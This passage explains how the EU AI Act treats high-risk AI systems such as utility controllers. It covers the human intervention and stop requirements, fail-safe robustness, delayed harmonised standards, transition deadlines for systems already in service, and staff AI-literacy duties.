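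The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that a person can intervene or stop them safely. It also requires them to be robust, which developers may achieve with backup or fail-safe plans, but it sets no maximum failure rate for those plans. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, but most are late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have so far produced one harmonised standard, on quality management.

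Many existing controllers will stay outside the rules for years. If a high-risk system is in service before 2 December 2027, the rules apply only if its design changes significantly after that date. It is less clear how this applies to a controller that retrains itself every day. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include a city's water utility, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

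Companies must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy for all AI systems, including those that are not high-risk, although the amended law doesn't require them to guarantee any particular level. This duty concerns how well people understand and use the AI, and doesn't require anyone to practise running the plant without it.
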